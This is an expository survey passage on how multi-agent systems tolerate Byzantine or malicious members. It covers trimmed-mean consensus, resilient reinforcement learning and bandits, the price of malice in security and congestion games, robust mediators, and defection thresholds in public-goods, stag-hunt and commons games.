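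Guaranteeing that they all end up at the same value is harder, because trimming also discards honest information. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) gives an example in which this prevents agreement. Ten agents are split into two groups of five, and each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to one partner in the other. The first group starts at 10 and the second at 20. With F = 1, each agent receives four values equal to its own and one that differs, and it discards the one that differs. The groups therefore stay at 10 and 20, even though all ten agents are honest.

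This network has connectivity 5, enough for exact agreement with two Byzantine agents under the classical conditions. The protocols that achieve this typically require every agent to know the whole network. With W-MSR, each agent needs only its neighbors' numbers, but the network must meet a stricter condition called *r-robustness*. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate, non-empty sets of agents, at least one set contains an agent with r or more neighbors outside that set. The network of two groups is only 1-robust, because each agent has just one neighbor in the other group.

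LeBlanc and colleagues proved that W-MSR brings the honest agents to agreement if the network is (2F + 1)-robust and no honest agent has more than F Byzantine neighbors (the *F-local* model). Robustness guarantees that either the set of agents with the highest numbers or the set with the lowest contains an agent with 2F + 1 neighbors outside its own set. Up to F of those neighbors may be Byzantine, and the agent may discard another F as too extreme, but at least one honest number from outside remains and pulls the agent toward the rest. Requiring only 2F-robustness would not be enough, because for every F above zero, some 2F-robust network fails (*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control*, 2022).

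A group of n agents in which everyone hears everyone is n/2-robust (rounded up), and *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) points out that no network of n agents does better. The theorem therefore covers at most one Byzantine agent in a group of five, two in a group of nine and 24 in a group of 100, or roughly a quarter. Because the theorem gives a sufficient condition, W-MSR may tolerate more Byzantine agents in particular networks.

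In a large, sparse network, the total number of Byzantine agents can be far more than F. With F = 1, a thousand agents could include dozens of Byzantine ones if no honest agent is next to two of them. But nobody chooses where the attackers are, and the assumption fails if two are next to the same honest agent.

Checking the network is also difficult. Zhang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given network is r-robust is coNP-complete for r ≥ 2, so no known method is fast on all large networks. However, they found that random networks, in which each pair of agents is linked with the same probability, become r-robust at about the same density at which they reach connectivity r. Gaps like the one in the two-group example are therefore unusual in networks without a deliberate structure. Setting F too high can also prevent convergence, even without an attacker. *Resilient Consensus via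 Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) describes robots with so few neighbors that they discard every number they receive and never converge. Self-Anchored Consensus, a method for groups of language-model agents, builds on the same kind of filtering.

### Learning a policy together

False reports can do more harm in reinforcement learning, because the agents act on what they learn. In an *actor-critic* method, each agent has a policy (the actor) and an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation (the critic). If the rewards are private, an agent cannot observe how well the team is doing, but it can send its critic's parameters to its neighbors and average theirs with its own until all the critics reflect the team's average reward.

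A single selfish agent can hijack this by ignoring what it receives and repeatedly sending parameters based on its own reward, so that the others learn policies that serve it. Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021) set out to prevent such attacks in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. They show with a small example that the obvious defence, trimming each parameter separately, can go wrong. Three honest agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in one state and −3, −2 and −1 in another. They describe the team average by an intercept and a slope, whose correct values are 2 and −4. A Byzantine agent keeps sending 5 and −10. With separate trimming, the honest agents estimated the average reward in the first state at above 3, which is more than any of them receives there.

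Figura and colleagues instead have each agent reduce a neighbor's message to a single number, an estimate of how far off the neighbor's prediction was in the latest step. The agent can do this because all agents observe the same state and describe it with the same features. It then applies W-MSR to these numbers. A liar can therefore influence each critic update through only one number, however many parameters it sends.

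The convergence theorem assumes at most F Byzantine agents, a (2F + 1)-robust network and critics that are linear in the features. All agents must observe the full state and everyone's actions, and the Byzantine agents' policies must eventually converge. The honest agents' policies then converge to a neighborhood of a local optimum for their own average reward. The more their rewards differ, the larger that neighborhood can be. If they all receive the same reward, the critics converge as they would without the false messages.

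For five fully connected agents, the condition allows one Byzantine member. The researchers also tested a neural-network version, which the theorem doesn't cover, on five agents that had to reach targets on a 6-by-6 grid without colliding. In separate tests, one agent was selfish, broken or deliberately hostile. In all three cases, the other four learned poor policies without trimming but nearly optimal ones when they trimmed with F = 1.

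However, "optimal" here means the honest agents' best policy *given what the Byzantine agents do*. If a Byzantine fisher emptied the lake every time, the theorem would still hold even though everyone would starve, because the honest fishers can correctly learn that nothing they do makes any difference.

#### What the team can't learn about itself

*On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (Hairi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) shows that if even one agent may be Byzantine, no algorithm can guarantee that the honest agents learn their own average reward. The result holds even though the task is easier than learning a policy, since the policy is fixed and the agents only have to estimate how much reward it brings the team. It also holds when every agent can talk to every other, n is at least 3f + 1, and the Byzantine agents act as instructed and lie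 only in their messages.

The reason is clear when four agents report rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 100. The average is 26.5 if the fourth agent is honest, but the honest agents' average is 2 if it is lying. Rewards are private, so the other three cannot check whether it is lying.

Hairi and colleagues then consider a weaker goal, in which the agents learn some weighted average of the honest rewards, with as many honest agents as possible getting a positive weight. They prove that no algorithm can always give a positive weight to more than |N| − f honest agents, where |N| is the number of honest agents. Suppose seven of ten agents report a reward of 0 and three report 1, and up to three may be lying (f = 3). If the three are lying, the only correct answer is 0. The algorithm can't distinguish this case from one where all ten are honest, so it must answer 0 in both, and in the second case three honest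 agents get no weight. When three of the ten are Byzantine, no algorithm can guarantee a positive weight for more than four of the seven honest agents.

A team that defends itself against f liars may end up pursuing a goal that leaves out f of its honest members, probably those with the most unusual interests. For example, on a lake where most fishers have other income and a few depend entirely on fish, a filter could treat those few as outliers. The defense itself causes this loss of collective welfare, so it can occur even when nobody is lying.

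### Learning which option is best

The limit returns to one half when all the honest agents face the same problem. In a *multi-armed bandit*, an agent repeatedly chooses among K options with unknown average rewards. Its *regret* after T rounds is the expected reward from always choosing the best option minus the expected reward from its own choices. Agents facing the same options can pool their results and waste fewer rounds on poor options.

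Hu, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits*, designed an algorithm called DeMABAR that keeps most of this advantage when some agents lie. It works in periods of increasing length. At the end of each period, agents tell their neighbors what they earned from each option, and each agent discards the highest and lowest reports before averaging. The algorithm must know a fraction α, below one half, such that at most α of any honest agent's neighbors are Byzantine. If every agent's neighborhood has v members, counting the agent itself, an honest agent's regret is at most of the order

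$$\frac{1}{1-2\alpha}\cdot\frac{\ln T}{v}\left(\frac{K}{\Delta}+\sum_{k}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_k}\right).$$

Δ_k is how much worse option k is on average than the best option, and Δ is the smallest such gap. The sum is over all options worse than the best. Regret falls as the number of neighbors grows.

The factor in front, 1/(1 − 2α), reflects the data lost to trimming. In a neighborhood of 20 with α = 0.4, an agent discards the eight highest and eight lowest reports and averages the other four, a fifth of the data, so the factor is 5. It is 1.25 for α = 0.1, 2 for α = 0.25 and 50 for α = 0.49. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 20 neighbors stop helping at about α = 0.475, where the factor reaches 20.

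Past that point, the honest agents can ignore the others' reports. Each one can still try the options itself and learn from its own rewards, so a majority of liars can deprive it of the benefit of cooperation but little more. This makes bandit problems unusually tolerant of adversaries. One agent's choice also doesn't change what the others earn, and Hu and colleagues count only the honest agents' regret, so a Byzantine agent's terrible choices of options don't add to the regret they count.

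### When the attack is an action

Most of these results concern harm done through messages. The theorems protect what the honest agents believe, but they either leave out the damage a Byzantine agent does through its own actions or take it as given. For example, if a Byzantine agent overfishes a shared lake, screening its messages doesn't restore the fish.

*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a central learner that plans an action for every member of a team. A fixed, hidden coalition sees the plan and may replace its own members' actions with any others. The learner observes its plan, the team's reward and the resulting state, but never finds out who is in the coalition or what it actually did. It aims to find a policy with the highest *security value*, the total reward the policy would still earn against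 the most damaging replacements.

This setup has no tolerance threshold. Sun and Wang do not limit the coalition's size, and the best achievable security value depends on what the coalition's members can do. If one member can take every fish in the lake, that value is close to zero, and a learner that reaches it has succeeded by this standard.

Learning a secure policy is hard because an attacker can hold back during training. Sun and Wang prove this with two agents, the second of which is known to be compromised. Each agent can play 0 or 1. The team earns 1 whenever the second agent plays 0. If the second agent plays 1, the team earns 1 only if the first agent has picked the "safe" action, and the learner doesn't know which action that is. If the attacker plays 0 in every episode, the team always earns full reward but learns nothing about which action is safe. After K episodes, any learning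 algorithm's policies will have fallen short of the best security value by a total of at least K/2 for one of the two possible safe actions.

Public feedback can therefore certify how well the team has done against the attacks that took place. It can't certify how the team would do against the worst attack. Sun and Wang make this split exact. The total shortfall in security is the shortfall in the rewards actually earned, measured against the best security value, plus a *response gap*, D_K, which measures how much milder the real attacks were than the worst ones possible. For K episodes of H steps each, with S states and A possible joint actions, their algorithm keeps the expected total below the order of

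$$H^2 S\sqrt{AK} + \mathbb{E}[D_K],$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. The first term grows more slowly than K, so its contribution per episode shrinks toward zero. The response gap need not shrink at all. It vanishes if the attacker does its worst in every episode, which leads to the odd conclusion that a team learns most about its security from an attacker that never holds back.

The algorithm also relies on a planning step that nobody has shown how to compute efficiently, and A grows exponentially with the size of the team. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions.

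The team's guaranteed reward also depends on what the coalition knows. Suppose an honest agent and a compromised one each choose 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 if the choices differ. A coalition that sees the plan can always match it, so the team is guaranteed nothing. If the coalition must choose without seeing the plan, the honest agent can toss a coin and guarantee an average of one half.

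## Proofs about games: the welfare cost of malicious players

Game theorists directly calculate how much welfare the other agents lose when some agents turn malicious. Most of their models also assume that the other agents are selfish rather than honest, so each does whatever is best for itself.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. The *price of anarchy* is the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost the group could achieve by cooperating fully. A price of 2 means selfish choices can double the group's total cost.

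### A virus on a grid

*When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) added Byzantine agents to a game about computer viruses. The n agents are computers on a grid, and each either pays 1 for antivirus software or goes unprotected. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads between unprotected neighbors. Infection costs L. An unprotected computer in a connected patch of k unprotected computers is infected with probability k/n, so its expected cost is Lk/n. Going unprotected is therefore cheaper than buying the software only in patches smaller than n/L.

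Suppose the grid has 99 rows and 100 columns, and L = 100. In one equilibrium, every other column is protected. Each exposed column is a patch of 99 computers with a 1% risk of infection, so an exposed computer's expected cost is 1, which equals the price of the software. The total cost is 9,900. A planner could cut it to about 4,500 by protecting a lattice of rows and columns that leaves only 4-by-4 patches exposed. But that arrangement isn't an equilibrium, because a computer between two patches could lower its expected cost from 1 to 0.33 by dropping its software, even though this would join the patches into one of 33 computers.

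The Byzantine agents in this model claim to have the software but don't. In a *Byzantine Nash equilibrium*, no selfish agent can lower the cost it *expects* by changing its own choice, given what it knows about the Byzantine agents. Moscibroda and colleagues measure welfare by the costs that the selfish agents actually pay. They leave out the Byzantine agents' costs, because otherwise those agents could do damage simply by hurting themselves. The *price of malice* for f Byzantine agents is

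$$\text{PoM}(f)=\frac{\text{PoB}(f)}{\text{PoB}(0)},$$

where PoB(f) is the cost of the worst Byzantine Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest cost achievable with full cooperation and no Byzantine agents. PoB(0) is the ordinary price of anarchy.

If the selfish agents don't know that Byzantine agents are present, a single Byzantine agent in a protected column joins the exposed columns on either side into one patch. The table shows the total cost to the selfish agents as more Byzantine agents join neighboring columns.

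| Byzantine agents | Adversarial fraction | Cost to the selfish agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9,900 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 10,099 |
| 10 | 0.10% | 20,890 |
| 20 | 0.20% | 51,880 |
| 49 | 0.49% | 254,851 |

The cost grows roughly with the square of f, because each new Byzantine agent adds a column to the patch and also raises the risk for every computer already in it. With 49 of them, all 50 exposed columns form a single patch, and every exposed computer has a 50% chance of infection. The selfish agents pay 26 times as much as before, about a quarter of what they would pay if nobody had bought the software. For s selfish agents, Moscibroda and colleagues prove that the price of malice is of the order

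$$1+\frac{f^2}{L}+\frac{f^3}{sL}$$

as long as f is below L/2 − 1, and of the order L from there on.

This turning point depends on the cost of infection but not on population size. If the grid had 10,000 rows instead of 99, for a population of a million, the same 49 agents would do about the same damage per computer. So no fixed fraction of malicious agents is safe at every population size, unlike in the agreement problem, where a group of any size can tolerate just under one third.

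Byzantine agents can also keep the others from ever settling on their choices. If one repeatedly announces that it has dropped its software and then that it has reinstalled it, its neighbors keep buying protection and abandoning it. Moscibroda and colleagues show that two such agents are enough to prevent an equilibrium in any network. One is enough on a simple chain, but not in a network where every computer is linked to every other.

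*Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (2018) shows, in a related model, that a suitable network design can remove all the inefficiency caused by leaving protection to individual agents, even when some nodes are Byzantine.

### When fear helps

The results change if the selfish agents know how many Byzantine agents there are, but not where they are. Moscibroda and colleagues assume that each selfish agent is extremely cautious and minimizes the cost it would incur if the Byzantine agents were in the worst possible places for it.

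Suppose there are four Byzantine agents on the 99-by-100 grid. An exposed column of 99 is no longer acceptable to the selfish agents, because a Byzantine neighbor could join it to another. In one equilibrium, the selfish agents also protect four cells in each exposed column, which leaves patches of 19. Even if the Byzantine agents join five of these patches, the resulting patch has 99 cells and an expected cost of 1. The selfish agents' total cost is at most about 6,100. This is less than both the 11,896 it could reach if they were unaware of the same four Byzantine agents and the 9,900 in the equilibrium with no Byzantine agents.

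Moscibroda and colleagues call this possible gain the *fear factor* and define it as the inverse of the price of malice. They prove that it can't exceed 48/√π, or about 27, but the proof doesn't show that a gain of any particular size occurs. The 6,100 figure comes from one favorable equilibrium, whereas the price of malice compares the worst ones.

The gain also depends on what caution leads agents to do. On the grid, selfish agents buy too little protection, so fear brings them closer to buying the amount that is best for the group. In a stag hunt, the cautious choice is to hunt hare, so fear would destroy cooperation. Fishers who expect someone to empty the lake may likewise rush to take the fish themselves. Even on the grid, agents can be too cautious. If they know of 99 Byzantine agents, all of them buy the software and pay 9,801 in total, more than twice the cost of the planner's lattice.

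### Malicious traffic

In a *congestion game*, agents choose routes through a network, and the delay on each road grows with the traffic on it. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (2008), in *Congestion Games with Malicious Players*, give one malicious player control of a small share of the traffic, which it routes so as to delay everyone else as much as possible. They define the price of malice as a rate. If D(ε) is the selfish drivers' average delay when a share ε of the traffic is malicious, then

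$$\text{PoM}=\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{D(\varepsilon)-D(0)}{\varepsilon\,D(0)}.$$

This price can be arbitrarily high. Suppose selfish drivers split evenly over ten parallel roads, but return roads let a malicious vehicle drive along all ten in turn. If 1% of the traffic does this, it adds 10% of the original load to each road, while the selfish traffic falls to 99% of its former level. The load on each road therefore rises by 9%. If delay is proportional to load, delay also rises by 9%, so the price of malice is 9. With m roads, the price is d(m − 1), where d is the percentage by which delay rises when load rises by 1%.

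The price of malice can also be negative, which Babaioff and colleagues call a *windfall of malice*. In their example, the malicious traffic clogs every road that can become congested. Some selfish drivers switch to a road with a fixed delay, and because they had been slowing each other down, all of them end up with shorter trips. Unlike the fear factor, this effect doesn't require extreme caution, since the drivers are just responding to the delays they face.

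*Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (Gairing, 2008) studies a finite number of agents, each malicious with a known probability. If delays are linear and all agents are equally likely to be malicious, the price of malice grows in proportion to Δ, the expected number of malicious agents. With Δ = 10, delay at the worst equilibrium in a large population is between 12 and 15 times the optimum, compared with 2.5 times when nobody is malicious. As on the grid, the number of attackers matters more than their share of the population.

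Gairing also found a game in which a tiny chance of malice more than halves the cost. Each of three agents can use two resources of its own or three that it partly shares with the others. If all three choose the larger bundle, each has a cost of 5 and can't lower it by switching alone. If all choose the smaller one, each has a cost of 2. A malicious agent would use all six resources, and the chance of this makes the larger bundle slightly worse than the smaller one. If each agent has a 1% chance of being malicious, the only equilibrium costs a selfish agent 2.04. Malice helps here only by eliminating a bad equilibrium, so it can't reduce the cost by a factor greater than the price of anarchy, which is 2.5 for these games.

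*The Effect of Malice on Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games* (Chakrabarty, Karande and Sangwan, 2009) models a cooperative team better than games with selfish drivers do, because a single controller routes all the non-malicious traffic to minimize its total delay. The paper defines the *cost of malice* as that delay divided by the delay the same share of traffic would have if everyone cooperated. On parallel roads with linear delays, the cost of malice is at most 1 + α/2 when a share α of the traffic is malicious. If a third of the traffic is malicious, the cooperative drivers' total delay is therefore at most a sixth longer than it would be if everyone cooperated. By comparison, a group in which a third of the members are Byzantine cannot guarantee agreement without signatures.

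Adding one route that runs through all the parallel roads removes this protection. The malicious player can send its traffic along that route, and the cost of malice then grows in proportion to the number of roads. The cost therefore has no upper limit across networks, even though the other drivers cooperate perfectly.

Figures from these papers aren't directly comparable, because each measure has a different baseline.

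| Measure | The other agents | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Price of malice (Moscibroda and colleagues) | Selfish, and either unaware or very cautious | The worst cost relative to the optimum, with and without f Byzantine agents |
| Price of malice (Babaioff and colleagues) | Selfish | The growth in delay as the malicious share rises from zero |
| Price of malice (Gairing) | Selfish, and aware of the odds | The worst cost relative to the optimum, with and without Δ expected malicious agents |
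| Cost of malice (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | Cooperative | Their cost relative to their share of the optimum |

Babaioff and colleagues criticize the 2006 definition because it divides one worst case by another, and the two may come from different games. Their own measure compares the same game with and without malicious players, but it only describes the effect of a very small share of them.

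### Replacing a trusted mediator

The prices above measure how much a group loses. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, ask when it loses nothing. They define two properties of a *joint strategy*, which is a plan for every agent:

- It is *k-resilient* if no coalition of up to k agents can deviate in a way that benefits even one of its members.
- It is *t-immune* if no group of up to t agents can make anyone else worse off, whatever they do.

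The survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* calls an equilibrium *(k,t)-robust* if its strategy is t-immune and remains k-resilient whatever any t agents do. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is (1,0)-robust.

This definition separates rational agents that collude for gain from agents that may do anything, and it protects payoffs directly. But it is very hard to satisfy. On the shared lake, no plan that gives the fishers a steady catch is even 1-immune, because one fisher can take all the fish.

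Some games do have robust equilibria if the agents can rely on a trusted mediator, which collects private information and tells each agent what to do. For example, several companies might want statistics on their combined data without showing the data to one another. Abraham and colleagues proved that the agents can replace the mediator by exchanging private messages among themselves if

$$n > 3k+3t.$$

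The condition comes from the way the agents share secrets. An agent can split a secret into n shares so that any m of them reveal it and fewer reveal nothing. m must be greater than k + t so that the k + t adversaries can't read the secret on their own. The other agents must also be able to recover the secret when the adversaries send false shares. Correcting each false share requires two shares beyond the m needed to reveal the secret, so m can be at most n − 2(k + t). Both limits on m can hold only if n > 3(k + t).

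The agents can withstand more colluders if they know one another's payoffs and have a *punishment*, a response that would leave the colluders worse off than if they had complied. The group then only has to detect the colluders' lies, which takes half as much redundancy as correcting them. The upper limit on m becomes n − k − 2t, and the condition becomes n > 2k + 3t.

*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) proved that these limits are the best possible in general and gave matching limits for other tools. The table applies the limits to 100 agents, ten of whom may collude.

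| Available to the agents | Condition | Largest t if n = 100 and k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages | n > 3k + 3t | 23 |
| Private messages, a punishment and known payoffs | n > 2k + 3t | 26 |
| A broadcast channel | n > 2k + 2t | 39 |
| Cryptography | n > k + 3t | 29 |
| Cryptography and a trusted system of public keys | n > k + t | 89 |

In the last three rows, an agent may still gain a small amount by deviating. When k = 0, the first condition becomes n > 3t, the classical limit. Without a punishment or cryptography, each rational colluder raises the required group size as much as a Byzantine agent does. The impossibility results show that *some* game needs a mediator when the group is below the limit, so a particular group below it may still manage without one.

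All this replaces the mediator but doesn't improve on it. If a Byzantine agent could ruin the others even when they have a mediator, satisfying n > 3k + 3t doesn't protect them.

### Selfish and Byzantine agents together

Aiyer and colleagues designed a backup service that applies a similar distinction to a working system. Their *BAR* model divides agents into Byzantine, altruistic and rational. Altruistic agents follow the protocol even when it is against their own interests, while rational ones follow it only if that serves them best. The service's rational users do best by following the protocol, so the service doesn't need any altruists.

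Its requirement of n ≥ 3f + 2 is one agent more than the classical 3f + 1. It is also the same as the cryptographic condition n > k + 3t with k = 1, which fits the assumption that selfish users act alone, although the two results concern different tasks. Moscibroda and colleagues note that, in this model too, Byzantine agents can make protocols easier to design if the rational agents are risk-averse.

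The guarantee for selfish agents holds only if the designer knows what they want. Abraham and colleagues point to the file-sharing network Gnutella, where a purely selfish user would share nothing. Almost 70% of users shared nothing, but the rest did share, and the top 1% of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses.

Incentives can also backfire. In *SoK*, a review of game-theoretic security models, Azouvi and Hicks (2019) describe an experiment in which a nursery began to fine parents who collected their children late. The parents treated the fine as the price of extra childcare and came even later. They didn't return to their earlier behavior when the nursery dropped the fine.

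## Population models: how payoffs set the breaking point

Thirty defectors in a population of 100 can leave the other agents' payoffs unchanged, or cut them by 30% or 80%. In the games below, the size of the loss depends only on the rules that turn actions into payoffs. Agents can only cooperate or defect, and none of them lie.

Three of the games come from *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which uses them to test strategies that language models write. The fourth is the four-player stag hunt in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*. The thresholds are this report's calculations from the payoffs in those papers. In these calculations, c is the share of agents that cooperate, and honest agents cooperate whatever the others do.

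### Public goods and shared risks

In the public goods game, each agent has one unit and either contributes it or keeps it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all the agents, including defectors. If a fraction c of the agents contribute, everyone receives 2c, and a defector also has the unit it kept. In a group of 100, a contributor gets back only 0.02 units from its own contribution, so each agent gains by defecting.

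The average payoff of all the agents is 2c + (1 − c), or 1 + c. It falls in a straight line from 2 when everyone cooperates to 1 when nobody does, so the group's total payoff has no breaking point in this game. The cooperators' own payoff, 2c, falls twice as fast. Their breaking point is at 50% defectors, beyond which each cooperator gets less than 1, the payoff each would get if everyone defected.

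In the collective-risk game, a disaster strikes unless at least m of the n agents contribute. If enough contribute, everyone receives 2. A defector keeps an extra 1 either way. With n = 100 and m = 50, the total payoff is 200 when no one defects. Each of the first 50 defectors adds 1 to the total, bringing it to 250, because enough contributors remain to prevent the disaster. The 51st defector causes the disaster. The total falls to 51, about half the 100 that universal defection would give, and the 49 remaining contributors get nothing.

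Selfish agents tend to use up this safety margin. While there are more than 50 contributors, any of them gains 1 by stopping. At exactly 50, a contributor that stops gains 1 but loses 2, so those remaining have a reason to continue. The group then has no margin left, and one more defector causes the disaster unless another agent starts contributing.

Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022), in *The art of compensation*, studied whether some members of a group make up for others who don't contribute. Six agents each decide whether to give up a tenth of their endowment. If too few do, all six probably lose everything they have left. Some members have fixed behavior, while the rest come from a population whose agents imitate those that earn more. The less the fixed members contributed, the more the others did. When the group needed three contributors and the risk of loss was high,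 groups whose fixed members rarely contributed still avoided the loss more than 90% of the time.

A group of six that needs five contributors can't compensate for two permanent defectors. Reliable contributors can also make a group vulnerable. When the fixed members contributed reliably, the others stopped contributing, which would leave the group exposed if the reliable members later failed.

### Stag hunts in fixed and changing groups

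In the stag hunt, four players who all hunt the stag get 10 each. If anyone hunts hare instead, the stag hunters get 0 and each hare hunter gets 3. A fixed group of four therefore can't withstand even one defector, who cuts the total payoff from 40 to 3.

The result is different if the game draws each group of four at random from a large population. Suppose a share z of the population are committed defectors that always hunt hare. A stag hunter's three partners all hunt stag with probability (1 − z)³, so hunting stag pays more on average while

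$$10(1-z)^3 > 3,$$

or z below about 33%. The population can bear this many because a defector spoils only the hunts it takes part in.

Honest agents lose nearly all the gains from cooperation before it abruptly ends at the breaking point. An honest agent's expected payoff from hunting stag is 7.3 with 10% defectors, and it falls to 5.1 with 20% and 3.4 with 30%. At the breaking point, hunting stag earns no more than hunting hare.

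The 33% also includes honest agents that hunt hare by mistake or out of caution. If 20% of the population are committed defectors, hunting stag stops being worthwhile once another 13% hunt hare, which is only about one in six of the remaining agents.

### A shared stock that regrows

In the commons game, n agents harvest a stock S that can't exceed a capacity K. In each round, a cooperator takes S/2n and a defector takes twice as much. The stock left after the harvest is S′ = cS/2, which then grows to

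$$S'+2S'\left(1-\frac{S'}{K}\right),$$

up to the limit of K. When the stock is small, the term in brackets is close to 1, so what is left roughly triples. The harvest multiplies the stock by c/2 and regrowth multiplies it by 3, so a small stock recovers only if 3c/2 is greater than 1. This means that c must exceed two thirds.

Above that limit, the stock settles at K(3c − 2)/c², where growth equals the harvest. The table shows the outcome for a capacity of four units per agent.

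| Cooperators | Steady stock (share of capacity) | A cooperator's catch per round | A defector's catch per round | Average catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2.00 | n/a | 2.00 |
| 90% | 86% | 1.73 | 3.46 | 1.90 |
| 80% | 63% | 1.25 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 70% | 20% | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

When the first 10% of the group defects, the average catch falls by only 5%, because most of what the cooperators lose goes to the defectors. The next 10% reduce it considerably more, and the 10% after that bring the average down by almost two thirds. Once defectors make up more than about 24% of the group, even they catch less than they would if everyone cooperated.

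Past the limit, the stock shrinks over many rounds. With 60% cooperators, it falls to 14% of capacity after ten rounds and 4% after twenty. Because the agents take shares of what remains instead of fixed amounts, the stock would still recover if enough of them went back to cooperating. A lake that dies below 5 tons can't recover once its stock falls below that level.

Under these rules, a Byzantine agent also can't take more than a defector's share, and holding back in some rounds would only leave more for the others. The commons therefore withstands just under one third of Byzantine agents, as long as the honest agents keep cooperating. This threshold matches the classical limit only because of the chosen growth rate, and has nothing to do with lying or agreement. If the growth rate were 3 instead of 2, a small stock would quadruple after each harvest and would survive as long as more than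 half the agents cooperated.

The other thresholds move just as easily.

| Game | What survives | Defectors tolerated | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public good that multiplies contributions by k | Cooperators' gain over universal defection | 1 − 1/k | 20% for k = 1.25, 50% for k = 2, 80% for k = 5 |
| Collective risk that needs m of n contributors | Protection from the disaster | 1 − m/n | 10% if 90 of 100 must contribute, 90% if 10 must |
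| Stag hunt in random groups of q, with payoffs of 10 and 3 | The advantage of stag over hare | 1 − 0.3^(1/(q−1)) | 70% for pairs, 33% for groups of four, 13% for groups of ten |
| Commons with growth rate g | The stock | (g − 1)/(g + 1) | 20% for g = 1.5, 33% for g = 2, 50% for g = 3 |

### When cooperation depends on the others

So far, the honest agents have cooperated no matter what, but many strategies are more cautious. Willis and colleagues write CC(x) for a *conditional cooperator* that cooperates in the first round, and after that only if at least x of the others cooperated in the previous round. Such an agent is hard to exploit, but if it stops cooperating in response to a defector, it can do far more damage than the defector did.

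Ten agents play the public goods game. One always defects, and the other nine are CC(1) through CC(9). In the first round, all nine cooperate. Each sees eight others cooperating, which is too few for CC(9), so it stops. The remaining eight now each see seven others, so CC(8) stops next. One more agent drops out every round until the tenth, when nobody cooperates. The single defector has brought the average payoff down to 1, compared with 1.9 if the nine had cooperated unconditionally.

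If a second CC(7) replaces CC(8), CC(9) still stops cooperating, but the remaining eight agents each see seven others cooperating. That is enough for all of them, so the cascade ends there and the average payoff stays at 1.8. The two groups have the same payoffs and the same defector, and differ only by one in one agent's requirement. Their average requirements are nearly equal (5 and 4.9), but the outcome depends on whether the sequence of requirements has a gap.

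If all the honest agents have the same requirement, the group shows no warning signs before cooperation collapses. A group of ten CC(5) agents can tolerate up to four of them becoming defectors. With five defectors, each remaining agent sees only four others cooperating, so they all stop in the second round. In the strictest group, where nine agents are CC(9), a single defection by the tenth makes the others stop in the next round. They never see enough cooperation to start again, even if the tenth cooperates from then on.

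People behave somewhat like this. In the *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* experiment, players who had defected were more likely to switch to cooperation when more of their neighbors had just cooperated. In some of the simulated populations in *Evolutionary advantages of turning points in human cooperative behaviour*, conditional cooperators and permanent defectors coexist. Cooperation is lower in these populations because the conditional cooperators respond to free riders by defecting.

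A cascade can also run backward. Suppose the group of CC(1) to CC(9) has collapsed and an agent that always cooperates replaces the defector. CC(1) sees one cooperator and joins it, CC(2) then sees two, and after nine rounds everyone is cooperating again. Replacing the defector with another conditional cooperator would not restore cooperation, because no one would cooperate first. *Cooperation without punishment* relies on a similar effect, in which a few altruists lead a majority of conditional cooperators. According to the paper, this may fail in small groups, where members can see more clearly that free riders earn more and may copy them.

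### How many committed cooperators turn a population

Researchers use evolutionary models to study how committed agents influence large populations whose ordinary members imitate one another. They use most of the models in this section to calculate how many committed cooperators it takes to spread cooperation, but the same mathematics can give the number of committed defectors it takes to destroy it.

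In the model by Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, every agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with every other. Two cooperators get 1 each, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets T, and all other payoffs are 0. From time to time, an ordinary agent copies the action of another agent, which it picks with a probability proportional to 1 − w + w × payoff. The number w is the *selection strength*, or how much success matters. At w = 0, agents copy at random. Masuda proved that all the ordinary agents end up cooperating if

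$$T \le 1+\frac{y}{w},$$

where y is the number of committed cooperators per ordinary agent. For T = 2, this requires committed cooperators to make up half the whole population when w = 1, but only 9% when w = 0.1.

The committed agents win because they influence others but never copy anyone. With w = 0.1 and T = 2, the most successful agent possible is only 22% more likely to be copied than the least successful. Ordinary agents therefore often copy cooperators even though defectors earn more, while committed cooperators never switch to defecting.

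Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, used a less forgiving rule. An agent compares its payoff with that of one other agent and copies it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(\text{other's payoff}\,-\,\text{own payoff})}}.$$

If the other agent earns 0.5 less, the probability is 38% when β = 1 but only 0.7% when β = 10. In simulations with 10,000 agents and β = 10, committed cooperators had almost no effect in a stag hunt until they made up about 15% of the population, when everyone else began to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, even 50% made little difference. The results differ because each new cooperator in a stag hunt makes cooperating more attractive to the next agent, while in a Prisoner's Dilemma it mainly gives defectors another agent to exploit.

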